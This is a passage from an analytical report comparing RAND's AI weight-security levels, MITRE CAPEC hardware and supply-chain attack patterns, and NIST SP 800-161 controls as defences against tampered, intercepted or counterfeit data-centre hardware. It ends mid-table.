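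The ratings are still better than a count of known cases, because many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. But nobody outside government can check what these experts based their numbers on. The analysis also mostly assumes that a foreign state is acting in secret. A government intercepting equipment on its own soil, where it controls customs, would have an easier job.

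### What should a company do at SL3, SL4 and SL5?

RAND generally places a defence at the lowest level whose attackers rate above 1 for the attack it is meant to stop, so protection against people who can physically break into a security chip appears at SL4. Each level also includes all the requirements of the levels below it.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware sourcing | Buy servers, staff devices and peripherals from reviewed, reputable suppliers; avoid those accused of espionage | Audit the source code of all hardware and validate it as secure | Build hardware in-house or use suppliers that highly reliable sources continuously vet and recommend; formally verify key components |
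| Inspection | Sweep the premises for intruders (for example hourly) and for unauthorised devices (for example monthly) | Automatically verify each device before it joins the network; keep checking for signs of compromise | Inspect devices on the isolated network (for example weekly) for drill holes, bugs and replaced cables |
| Physical access | Put two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints on every route from public areas to the machines | Guard every route with people and electronics; keep out phones, laptops and all third parties | Post several armed guards; let nobody work on the system alone |
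| Confidential computing | No specific requirement | Use it when available, with protection against physical attack | Where weights are not on an isolated network, keep them inside tamperproof devices |

The SL3 sourcing rule relies on the supplier's reputation, which is a poor guide to whether a particular server has been tampered with. The NSA altered genuine equipment in transit, so choosing a reputable brand would not have protected a buyer. The rule can also exclude too much, since a literal reading would rule out Supermicro because of a story that nobody has substantiated.

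At SL4, the source code audit should find flaws and perhaps backdoors in the firmware that a manufacturer discloses. RAND describes network cards and GPUs as a particularly large gap, and AI companies buy these parts in the greatest numbers. An audit of the design also can't show whether the delivered board matches it. Automatic device verification would probably miss an added circuit that doesn't change the firmware, as would ATT&CK's detection advice.

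Of these measures, only the weekly inspections at SL5 check the machines for physical changes. They happen after the server is on the isolated network, and an inspector looking for drill holes may not notice a replacement chip that looks like the original. The measures for SL3 to SL5 don't include inspecting servers on delivery, requiring sealed or escorted shipping, or recording who handled the servers in transit.

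Repair and disposal get less attention than installation. The SL4 ban on third parties would require the company's own staff to do the daily repairs in a large data centre. This is sensible but expensive, and it does not address where the spare parts have been. RAND describes discarded storage devices as an easy and low-risk source for attackers, yet the only measure it lists under disposal is shredding printed paper at SL2. At SL5, several people must approve any hard drive that leaves the isolated network. This rule would stop a careless technician, but an inspector who does not know that a failed board contains hidden storage would have no reason to apply the rule to it.

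Confidential computing was one of two points on which the experts overwhelmingly agreed. It uses a protected part of the processor, called a trusted execution environment, to keep data secret from the rest of the machine while the processor works on it. To protect weights this way, RAND says the environment must generate the encryption key itself and never release it. The environment must run only signed, previously audited code, which must output nothing except the model's answers. It must also withstand physical attacks, which the versions available for GPUs did not do in 2024.

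If all this worked, an implant reading traffic between an accelerator and the rest of the server would collect only encrypted data. Confidential computing offers less protection when someone has altered the accelerator itself, because the trusted environment is part of the chip.

SL5 goes further, calling for a device that does not yet exist. Banks and certificate authorities already use hardware security modules, which are sealed devices that work with a secret key without revealing it. RAND proposes a version that would hold, run and fine-tune a whole model but have no means of outputting the weights. RAND says the enclosure should meet "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, a US standard for cryptographic devices, but this must be a mistake, since the standard has only four levels. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require government help.

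Some of the experts doubted that these levels are set correctly. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If the second group is right, the extra spending on SL5 hardware would protect against ordinary state operations but not against the most determined ones.

AI companies' own policies were even less specific at the time. In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety policies that tied safeguards to a model's capabilities. According to RAND, such policies often named the attackers a company should be able to resist, but did not yet include concrete plans for security measures. A company could also adopt the SL4 measures as written without committing to any check on its shipments.

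### Algorithmic insights are easier to steal

RAND's second report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), is about a different target, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved, about every eight months, the computation language models needed for a given level of performance. The report uses the same five classes of attacker as the first, but lists 44 attack vectors and has its own scale of insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5.

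These levels supplement the protection of weights. A company that wants to protect its insights must first reach a suitable security level for the models that use them, partly because stolen weights can reveal how the company made them. It can still set different targets, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights, if it thinks attackers are more interested in the weights.

For hardware attacks, the main difference between stealing weights and stealing insights is how much data an implant has to send. A channel of one kilobit per second is far too slow for weights, but it could send a three-kilobyte note explaining a new training method in 24 seconds. Limiting the rate of outgoing data is therefore a strong defence for weights but almost useless for insights. A researcher's laptop or a microphone in a meeting room may also be a better source of insights than a data-centre GPU.

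Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore put more weight on people and buildings. Their participants thought that intelligence gathering through human sources and careless employees were highly feasible routes for attackers of every class, including amateurs. The report's central principle is compartmentalisation, dividing up people, systems and information so that few employees know a whole insight.

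From ISL3 up, companies need assurance about their suppliers. At ISL4 and ISL5, they can also divide up the supply chain, presumably so that no one supplier learns or touches too much, and work in isolated rooms that block electronic emissions. Shielding is more important for protecting ideas than for protecting weights, because an idea can easily leak through a side channel that is too slow to carry a model.

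Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also advise companies that may eventually need ISL4 or ISL5 to start planning supply-chain verification and physical infrastructure now, even if completion is years away. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, also from 2026, likewise treats hardware procurement as something to plan early. A company that orders servers before considering their provenance may have to replace them.

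### Copying weights, sabotage and obtaining chips

The 2024 report covers only attackers who want to copy or imitate a model. Other attackers may want to ruin a training run, interrupt a service or steal the accelerators.

To steal weights, an attacker has to get a large file out of the protected area, or at least the key that decrypts one. RAND suggests that at SL4 the hardware should limit all network output from that area to a small share of the weights each year, such as 5%. For a one-terabyte model, this is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 13 kilobits per second. RAND warns that a less precise or partial copy may still be useful, and advises companies to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than their file size. If the one-terabyte model were ten times smaller, an attacker using the whole allowance would still need two years to copy it.

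None of these measures would stop sabotage, because a saboteur doesn't need to take anything out of the building. An operator who worries about altered accelerators would do better to repeat a sample of calculations on other machines and investigate any results that disagree. Buying from several production batches should also help, since one altered batch would then affect only part of the computation. RAND notes that a company can compare its software with a trusted copy to detect tampering as well as theft, but this comparison would not reveal a worn or altered circuit.

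Some defences against theft make sabotage more effective. At SL5, staff must follow the security rules even when the system is down, so they are not allowed to connect outside equipment to an isolated network to fix an urgent fault. There is also no way to recover a lost encryption key. Both rules make the weights harder to copy, but they also help an attacker who only wants to cause delay.

The rule about outside equipment still has a good reason behind it. RAND warns that attackers may disrupt an important service in the hope that staff will hurriedly connect a debugging device to a network that should stay isolated. A company that studies sabotage and theft separately could miss that one can be a step towards the other.

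Some attackers want the chips rather than the weights. In one of RAND's examples, robbers broke into a data centre in Chicago, incapacitated the guard and took thousands of dollars' worth of server equipment. It was the fourth break-in there in two years. Encryption would protect any weights on such servers, but the thieves would still have working accelerators, so guards and inventories are more useful against this kind of theft.

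A state that lacks advanced chips is more likely to buy them through intermediaries than to steal them. The useful defences are then the ones that manufacturers, resellers and customs officers run, and the AI developer may not be involved. These defences can also interfere with other defences. For example, an operator who finds one of the trackers that US authorities reportedly hid in some servers would have trouble telling it from an attacker's implant.

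An attacker may pursue more than one of these aims, since anyone who steals a model also needs accelerators to run it. RAND estimated that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), so a thief would need far fewer chips than the developer used for training.

### What would another framework need to add?

RAND describes its attack vectors as the subset of kill chain steps that bring an attacker closer to the weights. It drew on ATT&CK, on ATLAS (MITRE's equivalent for attacks on AI systems) and on NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, but created its own categories to focus on weights and avoid unnecessary terminology. It does not name CAPEC, SP 800-161 or the System of Trust among its starting points. At SL3 it also asks companies to follow NIST SP 800-171, which is easy to confuse with SP 800-161 but is a standard for contractors that hold sensitive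 government information.

A framework that fills the gaps would need a separate entry for equipment that someone alters in transit, so that a security team can consider it separately from compromised chat software. It would also need checks for the day of delivery, for spare parts and for boards that leave the building, because RAND has few measures for any of these. It would have to treat sabotage as an aim in its own right. Since no operator can take apart every server, it would also need a way to decide which components deserve the most expensive inspection. A management controller with its own network connection should probably come before a cooling fan.

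## How does CAPEC describe physical, hardware and supply-chain attacks?

CAPEC (Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification) has a separate entry for hardware swapped in transit, unlike RAND's list of attack vectors. The project began in 2007 with attacks on software, and *Supply Chain Attack Patterns*, by Reed, Miller and Popick, traces its central idea to programming. Programmers use design patterns, which are reusable solutions to common problems, and an attack pattern applies the same idea to breaking a system. MITRE's *News & Events* (2023) gives the total as 559 patterns, and about one in eleven of them concerns supply chains.

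### Levels and fields

MITRE's *Supply Chain Risks*, a list of the supply-chain patterns, defines three levels of detail. A meta pattern describes a general approach, often without naming any technology. A standard pattern describes one technique, often a single piece of a complete attack. A detailed pattern applies a technique to a particular technology and should give the complete sequence of steps.

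Hardware Integrity Attack (CAPEC-440) is a meta pattern for changes to equipment already in use at the victim's site. In Malicious Hardware Update (CAPEC-534), a standard pattern below it, the attacker supplies a malicious replacement part. In Malicious Gray Market Hardware (CAPEC-535), a detailed pattern below that, the attacker sells altered spares through unofficial dealers to buyers who want a lower price or can no longer get the part from its original maker.

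MITRE recommends meta patterns for people still designing a system, such as an engineer deciding how spare parts will enter a data centre. Detailed patterns often call for one specific protection, so they are more useful for checking an existing system.

Every CAPEC entry has fields for a description, the attack's likelihood and typical severity, its steps (called the execution flow), its prerequisites, and the skills and resources an attacker needs. Other fields cover indicators (signs that the attack is happening), consequences, mitigations, examples and links to other catalogues. In many hardware entries, most of these fields are empty.

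### Reading CAPEC-522

The entry closest to interdiction is CAPEC-522, *Malicious Hardware Component Replacement*, a standard pattern. In this attack, an adversary replaces genuine hardware with faulty counterfeit or tampered hardware in the distribution channel, to disrupt the system or compromise it further after the buyer installs it. MITRE rates the likelihood low and the severity high.

The only prerequisite is physical access to the system after it leaves the manufacturer and before the victim deploys it. This entry therefore excludes factory insiders and repair technicians, whom other patterns cover. The attacker needs a high level of knowledge of the system's design and a high level of skill in making replacement components.

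CAPEC-522's execution flow has four steps, all before delivery. Attackers choose a system and a component, study how the system travels to its buyer, test their replacement on a system of their own, and make the swap. These steps correspond roughly to reconnaissance, weaponization and installation in the kill chain. CAPEC-522 therefore gives a fuller account than the kill chain of the attack before delivery, which is the part the kill chain handles worst. The kill chain is more useful for what happens after the buyer switches the system on, which CAPEC-522 barely covers.

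A buyer can make the second step harder by hiding how a server travels, because attackers who don't know this will struggle to intercept it. Cisco tried to do this with its decoy addresses.

In MITRE's example of the pattern, the adversary replaces a "math processor card" in an intercepted system with one that works the same way but has hidden functions. MITRE probably didn't have AI in mind, but the example applies to an AI server with little change because an accelerator is essentially a card that does mathematics.

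The entry ends with three mitigations for suppliers: use trusted shipping, such as vetted and insured couriers; protect critical components in transit with anti-tamper devices; and use packaging that resists or reveals tampering, with the components inspected on arrival. A company could usefully add these delivery checks to an SL4 plan, since RAND's measures lack them. However, the entry lists no indicators, so it doesn't explain how an inspector who finds the seals intact could tell the replacement card from the original.

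### From the Pentagon to CAPEC

Much of this material goes back to work for the US Defense Department. CAPEC-522 cites a 2013 MITRE report by John Miller, whose research the department sponsored. Miller also co-wrote the department's own catalogue of 41 patterns, *Supply Chain Attack Patterns*. Its pattern A2 has almost the same wording as CAPEC-522, and A2's advice on anti-tamper devices and packaging reappears in CAPEC-522's mitigations.

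CAPEC-522 was added in version 2.6 of CAPEC, on 23 June 2014, before the department's catalogue, which a reference elsewhere in CAPEC dates to August 2014. The most likely explanation is that both drew on Miller's 2013 report. Reed and colleagues also borrowed from CAPEC, and give its entries as the source for six of their patterns. They cite a 2012 edition, so parts of CAPEC's supply-chain material are probably older than version 2.6, although the recorded history of these entries starts with that version.

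Each of the department's patterns has 12 attributes, including who carries out the attack, where in the supply chain, and with what goal. CAPEC has no separate fields for these three. Reed and colleagues mark the physical movement of goods as a point of attack in ten patterns, eight of which involve hardware or firmware. Only one of those eight, on malware in replacement server motherboards, has disclosure of information among its goals. The goals of the other seven are disruption, corruption or destruction. That focus makes sense for a weapon system, which must work when it is needed, but an AI company also has to worry about an implant that leaks the weights while leaving everything working. CAPEC-522 is broader, since its "additional compromise" could include theft.

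The catalogue also covers a narrow range of attackers. In the patterns about goods in transit, they are shipping staff, a supplier's employees or workers at the manufacturer. None is a government agency that has a package diverted to its own workshop, as the NSA did. Vetting couriers is a sensible defence against a corrupt driver, but a much weaker one against a state that can order the courier company to hand over a box.

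According to Reed and colleagues, 19 of the 41 patterns come from multiple sources, including interviews with supply-chain practitioners. Only four cite news stories or web posts. One of the four, the motherboard pattern, is based on a July 2010 Slashdot post about Dell shipping infected motherboards, and CAPEC has a very similar entry (677). The sources for A2 are NIST's guide to risk assessments and an earlier MITRE catalogue of attack methods. CAPEC-522 therefore describes an attack that experts consider possible, but it cites no case of one.

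For hardware this is partly an advantage over ATT&CK, because a catalogue of conceivable attacks can include the ones that nobody has caught.

### Three overlapping categories

CAPEC also groups its meta patterns into categories by domain. The three categories relevant to hardware are *Supply Chain* (437), with eight meta patterns, *Physical Security* (514), with seven, and *Hardware* (515), with 24. A pattern can belong to several categories.

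| Meta pattern | Supply Chain | Hardware | Physical Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modification During Manufacture (438) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Manipulation During Distribution (439) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardware Integrity Attack (440) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware Fault Injection (624) | No | Yes | No |
| Bypassing Physical Security (390) | No | No | Yes |
| Physical Theft (507) | No | No | Yes |

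Only two meta patterns, Excavation (116) and Hardware Integrity Attack, appear in all three categories. Excavation is a very general pattern about probing a target for information. MITRE's *Hardware Integrity Attack* describes an adversary who exploits weak maintenance procedures to change a component, or install a new one, at the victim's site. This attack fits all three categories because the bad part is hardware, may come through the supply chain, and requires access to the building to install.

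Tampering in transit is a physical attack, but the Physical Security category doesn't include it. A team that planned its defences from that category alone would prepare for break-ins and lock-picking but not for someone opening a crate at a freight depot. The category includes a pattern called Interception (117), but it covers intercepting data, not goods.

Patterns 439 and 440 are divided by the moment of deployment, which makes spare parts hard to classify. For example, someone might alter a replacement accelerator in a warehouse before a technician fits it to a server that has been running for a year. The tampering happens in distribution, which suggests CAPEC-522, but the attack reaches the server through a repair, which suggests Malicious Hardware Update. An analyst should look up both entries, because neither clearly covers the whole sequence.

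### Counting the supply-chain patterns

The *Supply Chain Risks* view, a list MITRE added in September 2022, groups patterns by the six phases of a supply-chain life cycle from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). MITRE gives a total of 51 patterns, but counting the entries yields 50 different ones, 18 of which appear in two phases.

| Phase | Patterns | Hardware or firmware | Software | Either, or documents and data |
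|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Development and Production | 20 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Distribution | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Acquisition and Deployment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sustainment (upkeep and repair) | 35 | 13 | 17 | 5 |
| Disposal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All phases, without repeats | 50 | 22 | 18 | 10 |

MITRE does not label its patterns as hardware or software, so the last three columns involve some judgement. For instance, the hardware column includes two patterns in which attackers use software to exploit a flaw in a processor's design. Moving a few patterns between columns would not change the overall finding that hardware is well represented, but nearly all of the patterns are about what happens in the factory or after deployment.

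Only four patterns concern distribution, the phase in which interdiction happens. The meta pattern Manipulation During Distribution (439) has three standard patterns below it, which cover hardware replacement (522), malicious software installed in transit (523), and a corrupted process at a firm that assembles systems from other companies' parts (524).

CAPEC's small number of patterns does not by itself show poor coverage, because the count depends on how finely a catalogue divides its subject. The Defense Department's catalogue has four patterns in which someone swaps or intercepts hardware on its way to the buyer. They differ mainly in who does it and at which point, and CAPEC-522 can cover all four.

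The lack of detail is a bigger problem. Of the 50 patterns in the view, 32 are at the detailed level, and none of those is in the distribution phase. CAPEC has detailed patterns for altering the design of a custom chip and for faking a software project's popularity, but none for swapping a network card or a management controller in transit. The motherboard pattern comes closest to covering the management controller, but it is about malware inserted during development or an update, and MITRE lists it under sustainment.

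Someone may also intercept a shipment for reasons other than altering the equipment. None of the 50 patterns covers hiding a tracker in a shipment, as US authorities reportedly did with AI servers. No distribution pattern covers someone who opens a device, copies its stored keys or data, and sends the device on unchanged. The Physical Theft pattern covers stolen equipment but is outside this view.

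The only pattern in the acquisition and deployment phase, Data Injected During Configuration (CAPEC-536), is about false data that someone loads into a system while setting it up. The phase contains nothing about delivery, so a reader looking there for what to do when a server arrives will miss the inspection advice in CAPEC-522.

CAPEC covers repairs much better. Seventeen patterns appear only under sustainment, and eight of these concern physical parts or changes to installed hardware, including counterfeit components, grey-market spares and parts swapped directly on the machine. This coverage is helpful for AI data centres, where hardware fails daily. Reed and colleagues' catalogue likewise includes five attacks that target only the sustainment supply chain.

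CAPEC has one pattern for disposal, Retrieve Data from Decommissioned Devices (675). It mentions internal memory chips as well as storage devices, so it could cover a discarded board with hidden storage. This is an improvement on RAND, whose disposal measures cover only paper.

### How useful are the hardware entries?

CAPEC-522 turns out to be unusually complete. The table compares it with four other hardware and distribution entries.

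| Entry | Level | Likelihood and severity | Execution flow | Examples | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation During Distribution (439) | Meta | Not given | None | Two, both about software | None |
| Malicious Hardware Component Replacement (522) | Standard | Low, high | Four steps | One | Three |
| Hardware Integrity Attack (440) | Meta | Low, high | None | None | None |
| Physically Hacking Hardware (401) | Standard | Low, high | None | One | None |
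| Design for FPGA Maliciously Altered (674) | Detailed | Low, high | None | One | Four |

A meta pattern can reasonably be brief, since the patterns below it should supply the detail, as CAPEC-522 does for MITRE's *Manipulation During Distribution*. But *Physically Hacking Hardware* is a standard pattern, and it describes a serious risk for a data centre. MITRE gives the example of a maintenance subcontractor who secretly replaces a hard drive with one that contains a backdoor, but the entry offers no advice on reducing that risk.

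CAPEC's detailed patterns do not always meet MITRE's own definition, which calls for a complete execution flow. The entry on FPGAs (chips whose circuits the customer can reprogram) has no execution flow in MITRE's *ATT&CK Related Patterns*, which reproduces the entry in full.

The ratings do not help set priorities, because all six rated hardware entries, including MITRE's *Hardware Component Substitution* and *Hardware Design Specifications Are Altered*, have low likelihood and high severity. The ratings also do not distinguish between attackers. A "low" likelihood is probably right for an ordinary company, but it should not much reassure a firm that trains leading models, given how highly RAND's experts rated supply-chain attacks by states.

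The examples are short and hypothetical. By contrast, CAPEC's entry on credential stuffing, in which attackers try stolen passwords on other websites, describes a 2014 attack on the bank JPMorgan Chase and lists indicators and eight mitigations. Part of the reason for this difference is surely that companies notice and report stolen passwords far more often than altered boards.

CAPEC's mitigations help some readers more than others. For the FPGA pattern, MITRE advises buyers to use the Pentagon's Trusted Foundry Program, require secure configuration management from suppliers, know the provenance of chips, and assess vendors before buying. It gives similar advice about malicious code planted during chip programming.

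Trusted Foundry suppliers are accredited chip companies that serve the US military. An AI company cannot realistically get its main accelerators from them, because it buys a commercial product from a designer that has already chosen the foundry. Accreditation does not guarantee security either, since in one of the Defense Department's attack patterns (A24) the adversary gets into the design process inside an accredited supplier. The advice on provenance is more practical for AI companies, but the entry does not specify what records to ask for or how to check them.

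### Links to ATT&CK and to hardware weaknesses

MITRE builds CAPEC's view 658 with an automatic filter that selects every pattern with a link to ATT&CK. Patterns also inherit links from their parent pattern, so a pattern without a link of its own may still have a counterpart in ATT&CK. ATT&CK does not apply this inheritance rule.

Hardware Integrity Attack, the FPGA pattern and CAPEC-522 all link to the same ATT&CK entry, T1195.003. One of these attacks happens in transit, one at the victim's site and one where somebody programs a chip, so an analyst who follows the link from CAPEC to ATT&CK loses the information about when the attack happened. The link works better in the other direction, because an analyst who starts from the ATT&CK entry can use CAPEC to list the different ways the hardware could have been altered.

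T1195.003 does not exactly match Hardware Integrity Attack, because it covers only tampering before delivery. A spare part altered before delivery fits both, but a technician's modification of a running server fits only the CAPEC entry. MITRE also links the entry to T1200 (Hardware Additions), which would not cover a modified chip.

CAPEC also links its attack patterns to the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the flaws that make attacks possible. In January 2023 MITRE added 58 of these links, along with explanations for the patterns that still had none.

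Two of the links concern physical attacks. AKAOMA's *CAPEC-401 Physically Hacking Hardware*, a copy of the CAPEC entry, lists improper physical access control (CWE-1263) as the related weakness. For Manipulation During Distribution, CVE Find's *Manipulation During Distribution* (2014) lists CWE-1269, a product released with pre-production or manufacturing settings. If a manufacturer forgets to switch off a factory test mode, for example, someone in a warehouse may find it easier to alter the device. A buyer can ask the manufacturer about such settings before ordering, which CAPEC-522 does not suggest.

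CWE's 2025 list of the most important hardware weaknesses also describes designers' mistakes, including poorly protected debugging ports and leaks through physical side channels. Fixing these hinders an attacker who gets hold of a server, but an attacker can still intercept a server with no design flaws and add a component to it. CWE is therefore most useful for questioning chip and server makers, and much less useful for protecting servers during delivery.

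### Is CAPEC still maintained?

MITRE released CAPEC 3.7 in February 2022, 3.8 in September and 3.9 on 24 January 2023. Version 3.9 added four patterns and updated 56. MITRE then asked CAPEC's users for "immediate feedback" in a short survey, which it closed in March 2023. By January 2026 it had posted nothing further on CAPEC's news page, and the entries were still labelled version 3.9 that year.

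CAPEC has gone more than three and a half years without a new version, while MITRE has continued to revise ATT&CK regularly. It would be premature to call CAPEC abandoned, because the catalogue is still online and the news page has no announcement that the project has ended. Some of the effort may have moved to MITRE's System of Trust, though this is only a guess. MITRE's Robert Martin presented the System of Trust alongside CAPEC at a meeting of CAPEC users in February 2022.

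The pause harms some parts of the catalogue more than others. CAPEC-522 is still a good description of how someone can swap a component in a warehouse, because the methods have not changed much since 2014. The links to other catalogues age faster. MITRE last matched CAPEC to version 12 of ATT&CK, which is now at version 20. The supply-chain patterns also contain nothing specific to AI accelerators or model weights, so a company that wants such entries may have to write its own.

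MITRE's entry for Manipulation During Distribution also has an outdated reference, the October 2021 draft of the revised SP 800-161. NIST's final version is a better source for the safeguards missing from that entry.

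## What does NIST SP 800-161 advise against tampered and counterfeit hardware?

CAPEC-522 gives sensible advice on couriers and inspections, but a buyer still has to make someone responsible for following it. NIST SP 800-161 is a guide to doing that. Its first edition was *Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (2015). In May 2022 NIST replaced it with *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations*, a revision by Boyens, Smith and colleagues. NIST updated the revision in November 2024. It abbreviates cybersecurity supply chain risk management as C-SCRM.

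### Who has to follow it?

NIST writes this guidance for US federal agencies under a 2014 information-security law. It does not apply to national security systems unless the officials responsible for them approve, so it probably did not govern the classified systems that received some of Onur Aksoy's counterfeit Cisco equipment. Companies can follow it voluntarily.

Most of NIST SP 800-161 is advice, even for federal agencies. Boyens and colleagues mostly write what an organisation "should" do, expect each one to adapt the guidance to its size and risks, and set out no fixed steps for completing a programme. However, a 2018 law requires agencies to report on how well they manage supply-chain risk.

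A contract can also bind a company. For many controls, an agency should require its prime contractors, the firms it deals with directly, to comply and to pass the requirement on to their subcontractors, which NIST calls flow-down. An AI company that sells to the government may therefore have to meet controls it could otherwise ignore. It can also put the same terms in its own contracts with server makers, if they accept.

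### Three levels and four steps

NIST SP 800-161 divides the management of supply-chain risk among three levels of an organisation. At the enterprise level, executives decide how much risk to accept and write a strategy and policy. At the mission and business process level, programme and purchasing managers adapt the strategy to their own area. At the operational level, engineers, system owners and contracting staff write a plan for each system and carry it out. The head of the organisation remains accountable for all of it.

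At an AI company, executives might decide that no server of unknown history may join the cluster that holds the best model. The managers who buy hardware would then choose suppliers and contract terms that fit this rule, and the data-centre team would decide who may open each machine and when.

People at all three levels repeat a cycle of four steps:

- **Frame:** they set out their assumptions, such as which attackers they expect, what they can afford and how much risk they will tolerate.
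- **Assess:** they combine what they know about threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact.
- **Respond:** they choose controls and put them in place.
- **Monitor:** they check whether the controls work and watch for changes in the supply chain. If a server maker moves its assembly to another factory, for example, they should assess the risk again.

Organisations use this cycle mainly at the upper two levels. For an individual system, they feed the results into NIST's Risk Management Framework, a separate seven-step process.

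Framing and assessing both include a criticality analysis, which helps staff decide which components deserve the most expensive inspection, a question RAND's plans leave open. Staff start with the organisation's most important activities and identify the systems and components these depend on. They also take individual components and ask what would happen if each one failed or someone compromised it. Boyens and colleagues define a critical process as one whose disruption, corruption or loss would probably harm the mission. A management controller that leaks weights might not meet that definition, because everything keeps running. But they also treat any component with "unmediated access", such as a power supply, as critical, so a management controller should qualify.

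### What must buyers and suppliers do?

Most of the controls come from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. Boyens and colleagues add supply-chain guidance to these and introduce two new controls. The letters in a control's name show its family: SR for supply chain risk management, PE for physical and environmental protection, and MA for maintenance.

In the table, "baseline" means NIST's starting set of controls for supply-chain risk, which is the SP 800-53 controls for low-impact systems plus some additions. The guidance often describes only what the buyer does, so the table marks where the supplier's part is implied.

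| Control | What the buyer does | What the supplier provides | Baseline? | Flow-down? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance (SR-4) | Documents the provenance of systems, components and their data throughout their life | The information for these records (implied) | No | No |
| Tamper resistance and detection (SR-9) | Applies it at least to critical components | Tamper protection for critical products, which the buyer assesses | No | No |
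| Inspection (SR-10) | Inspects critical systems and components before use and periodically afterwards | Its own inspections, as the contract requires | Yes | Yes |
| Component authenticity (SR-11) | Sets an anti-counterfeit policy, trains staff, scans critical components and reports counterfeits | Genuine parts, including in repairs | Yes, except scanning | No |
| Component disposal (SR-12) | Sets disposal policies and procedures | Nothing specified | Yes | No |
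| Delivery and removal (PE-16) | Secures transport, validates what arrives and verifies that data has been wiped | Secure shipping (implied) | Yes | No |
| Asset tracking (PE-20) | Tracks equipment in transit and in storage where practical | Cooperation with tracking (implied) | No | No |
| Timely maintenance (MA-6) | Buys spares from the original maker or authorised sellers and keeps a stock of critical ones | Proof that it is an authorised seller | No | No |
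| Maintenance monitoring (MA-8) | Tracks failure rates and reports abnormal performance | Corrections when the buyer reports faults (implied) | No | No |

Inspection is the only control in the table that is both in the baseline and subject to flow-down. One purpose of inspection is to confirm that tamper protection is in place, but the baseline does not include tamper protection. An agency that applied only the baseline could therefore check for seals that it had never asked the supplier to fit. The inspector might also have no record of who had handled the machine, because the baseline does not include provenance either.

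The provenance control in NIST SP 800-161 gives little guidance on hardware. Apart from one general sentence, it covers software bills of materials, which list the components in a program. It doesn't specify what a buyer of GPU servers should record, so the buyer would have to decide whether to ask for serial numbers, the names of factories and warehouses, or a signature each time the equipment changes hands. The guidance is meant to accompany SP 800-53, so a reader who wants the full text of a control needs both documents.

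NIST SP 800-161 gives more specific advice on counterfeits. A buyer can keep lists of approved bidders and manufacturers. It should also set up a way to report counterfeits to bodies such as the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program, through which US agencies and companies share information about faulty parts. Repair contracts should also cover the authenticity of parts. This matters in a data centre, where a repair firm may fit more parts in a year than the purchasing department orders directly.

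### Can a buyer protect a delivery?

The control on delivery and removal comes closest to the checks that RAND left out. It covers securing transport, validating components on arrival, and verifying that equipment has been wiped. It is very short, so a buyer has to work out what secure transport means for a pallet of servers, considering how critical the components are and where they will be used.

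Boyens and colleagues recommend tracking equipment between sites with radio tags, among other technologies, in the hope of making it harder to divert a component and replace it with a counterfeit. A tracker that reports its location might also show that a crate had stopped somewhere unexpected, as the NSA's intercepted equipment must have done. It would not show what happened there, and an interceptor who found the tracker could leave it in an ordinary depot while tampering with the equipment. Agreeing on trackers beforehand also lets staff who find one inside a server check whether it is supposed to be there.

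The most useful advice against interdiction is in a different family of controls, on protecting systems and communications. Under concealment and misdirection (SC-30), a buyer can vary its delivery firms and routes and change where it receives, tests and stores equipment. It can have critical components sent to a central or trusted third-party depot, which hides who will use them. It can also send a component and the information about it through separate channels. A related control (SC-37) calls for checking people's credentials and authorisation before releasing critical components to them during delivery.

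These measures extend the idea behind Cisco's decoy addresses and go further than anything in CAPEC-522. None is in the baseline. They should work better for small orders. A few replacement boards can pass through a depot unnoticed, but an order for 10,000 accelerators is hard to disguise because few organisations could have placed it.

### Repairs, spares and disposal

NIST SP 800-161 treats maintenance as part of the supply chain, which suits AI data centres because they need constant repairs. A buyer should get spares from the original manufacturer if possible, then from an authorised distributor, then from an authorised reseller. If spares are only available on the secondary market, the buyer should assess the risk first, for instance by checking whether the seller has a history of counterfeits or a criminal record. Keeping a stock of critical spares also helps, because a company that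 has none when a cluster fails is more likely to buy from whichever seller can deliver fastest.

This order of preference would have kept out much of Aksoy's equipment if buyers had verified each seller's status, but it would not help against interception.

Other controls deal with the people who do repairs. Contractors should meet the same requirements as the organisation's own maintenance staff. Permission to enter a data centre should specify what a visitor may do there, such as view, connect or remove equipment. If a supplier services components elsewhere, the buyer should make sure that its data has been removed from them and that they are tested for malicious additions before they come back. CAPEC's hardware entries have no equivalent advice against a maintenance subcontractor who secretly swaps a drive.

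NIST SP 800-161 includes a new control on maintenance monitoring (MA-8), which calls for organisations to track failure rates so that they can plan replacements and help suppliers improve. The publication does not mention it, but the same records could expose a foundry that had made some accelerators wear out early, because someone comparing failures by production batch might see that one batch was failing far more often than the rest. The control also calls for technical staff to look for root causes, which is the step that busy repair teams are most likely to skip.

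The disposal control in NIST SP 800-161 is one sentence, which says that security staff can help to establish suitable policies. The rules on storage media are more helpful because they also cover whole routers and servers that contain permanent storage. A buyer that follows them would wipe or destroy more than loose hard drives. Wiping would miss an implant's hidden memory, though, so destroying the whole board is safer for equipment that has handled model weights.

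### A counterfeit part, from threat to response

An appendix to SP 800-161 contains a form called the Risk Exposure Framework and six invented scenarios that show how to fill it in. The second scenario is about counterfeit telecommunications equipment.

A fictitious ABC Company expects to run a system for ten more years, with a required uptime of 99.9%. The system contains more than 1,000 copies of a $200 part, and about 10% of them need replacing each year. The original manufacturer no longer sells the part. It offers a newer one, but changing the system to accept it would cost about $1 million. Otherwise, the outside firm that maintains the system must find replacements on the secondary market, where counterfeits of such parts are common.

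| Field | What the company enters |
|---|---|
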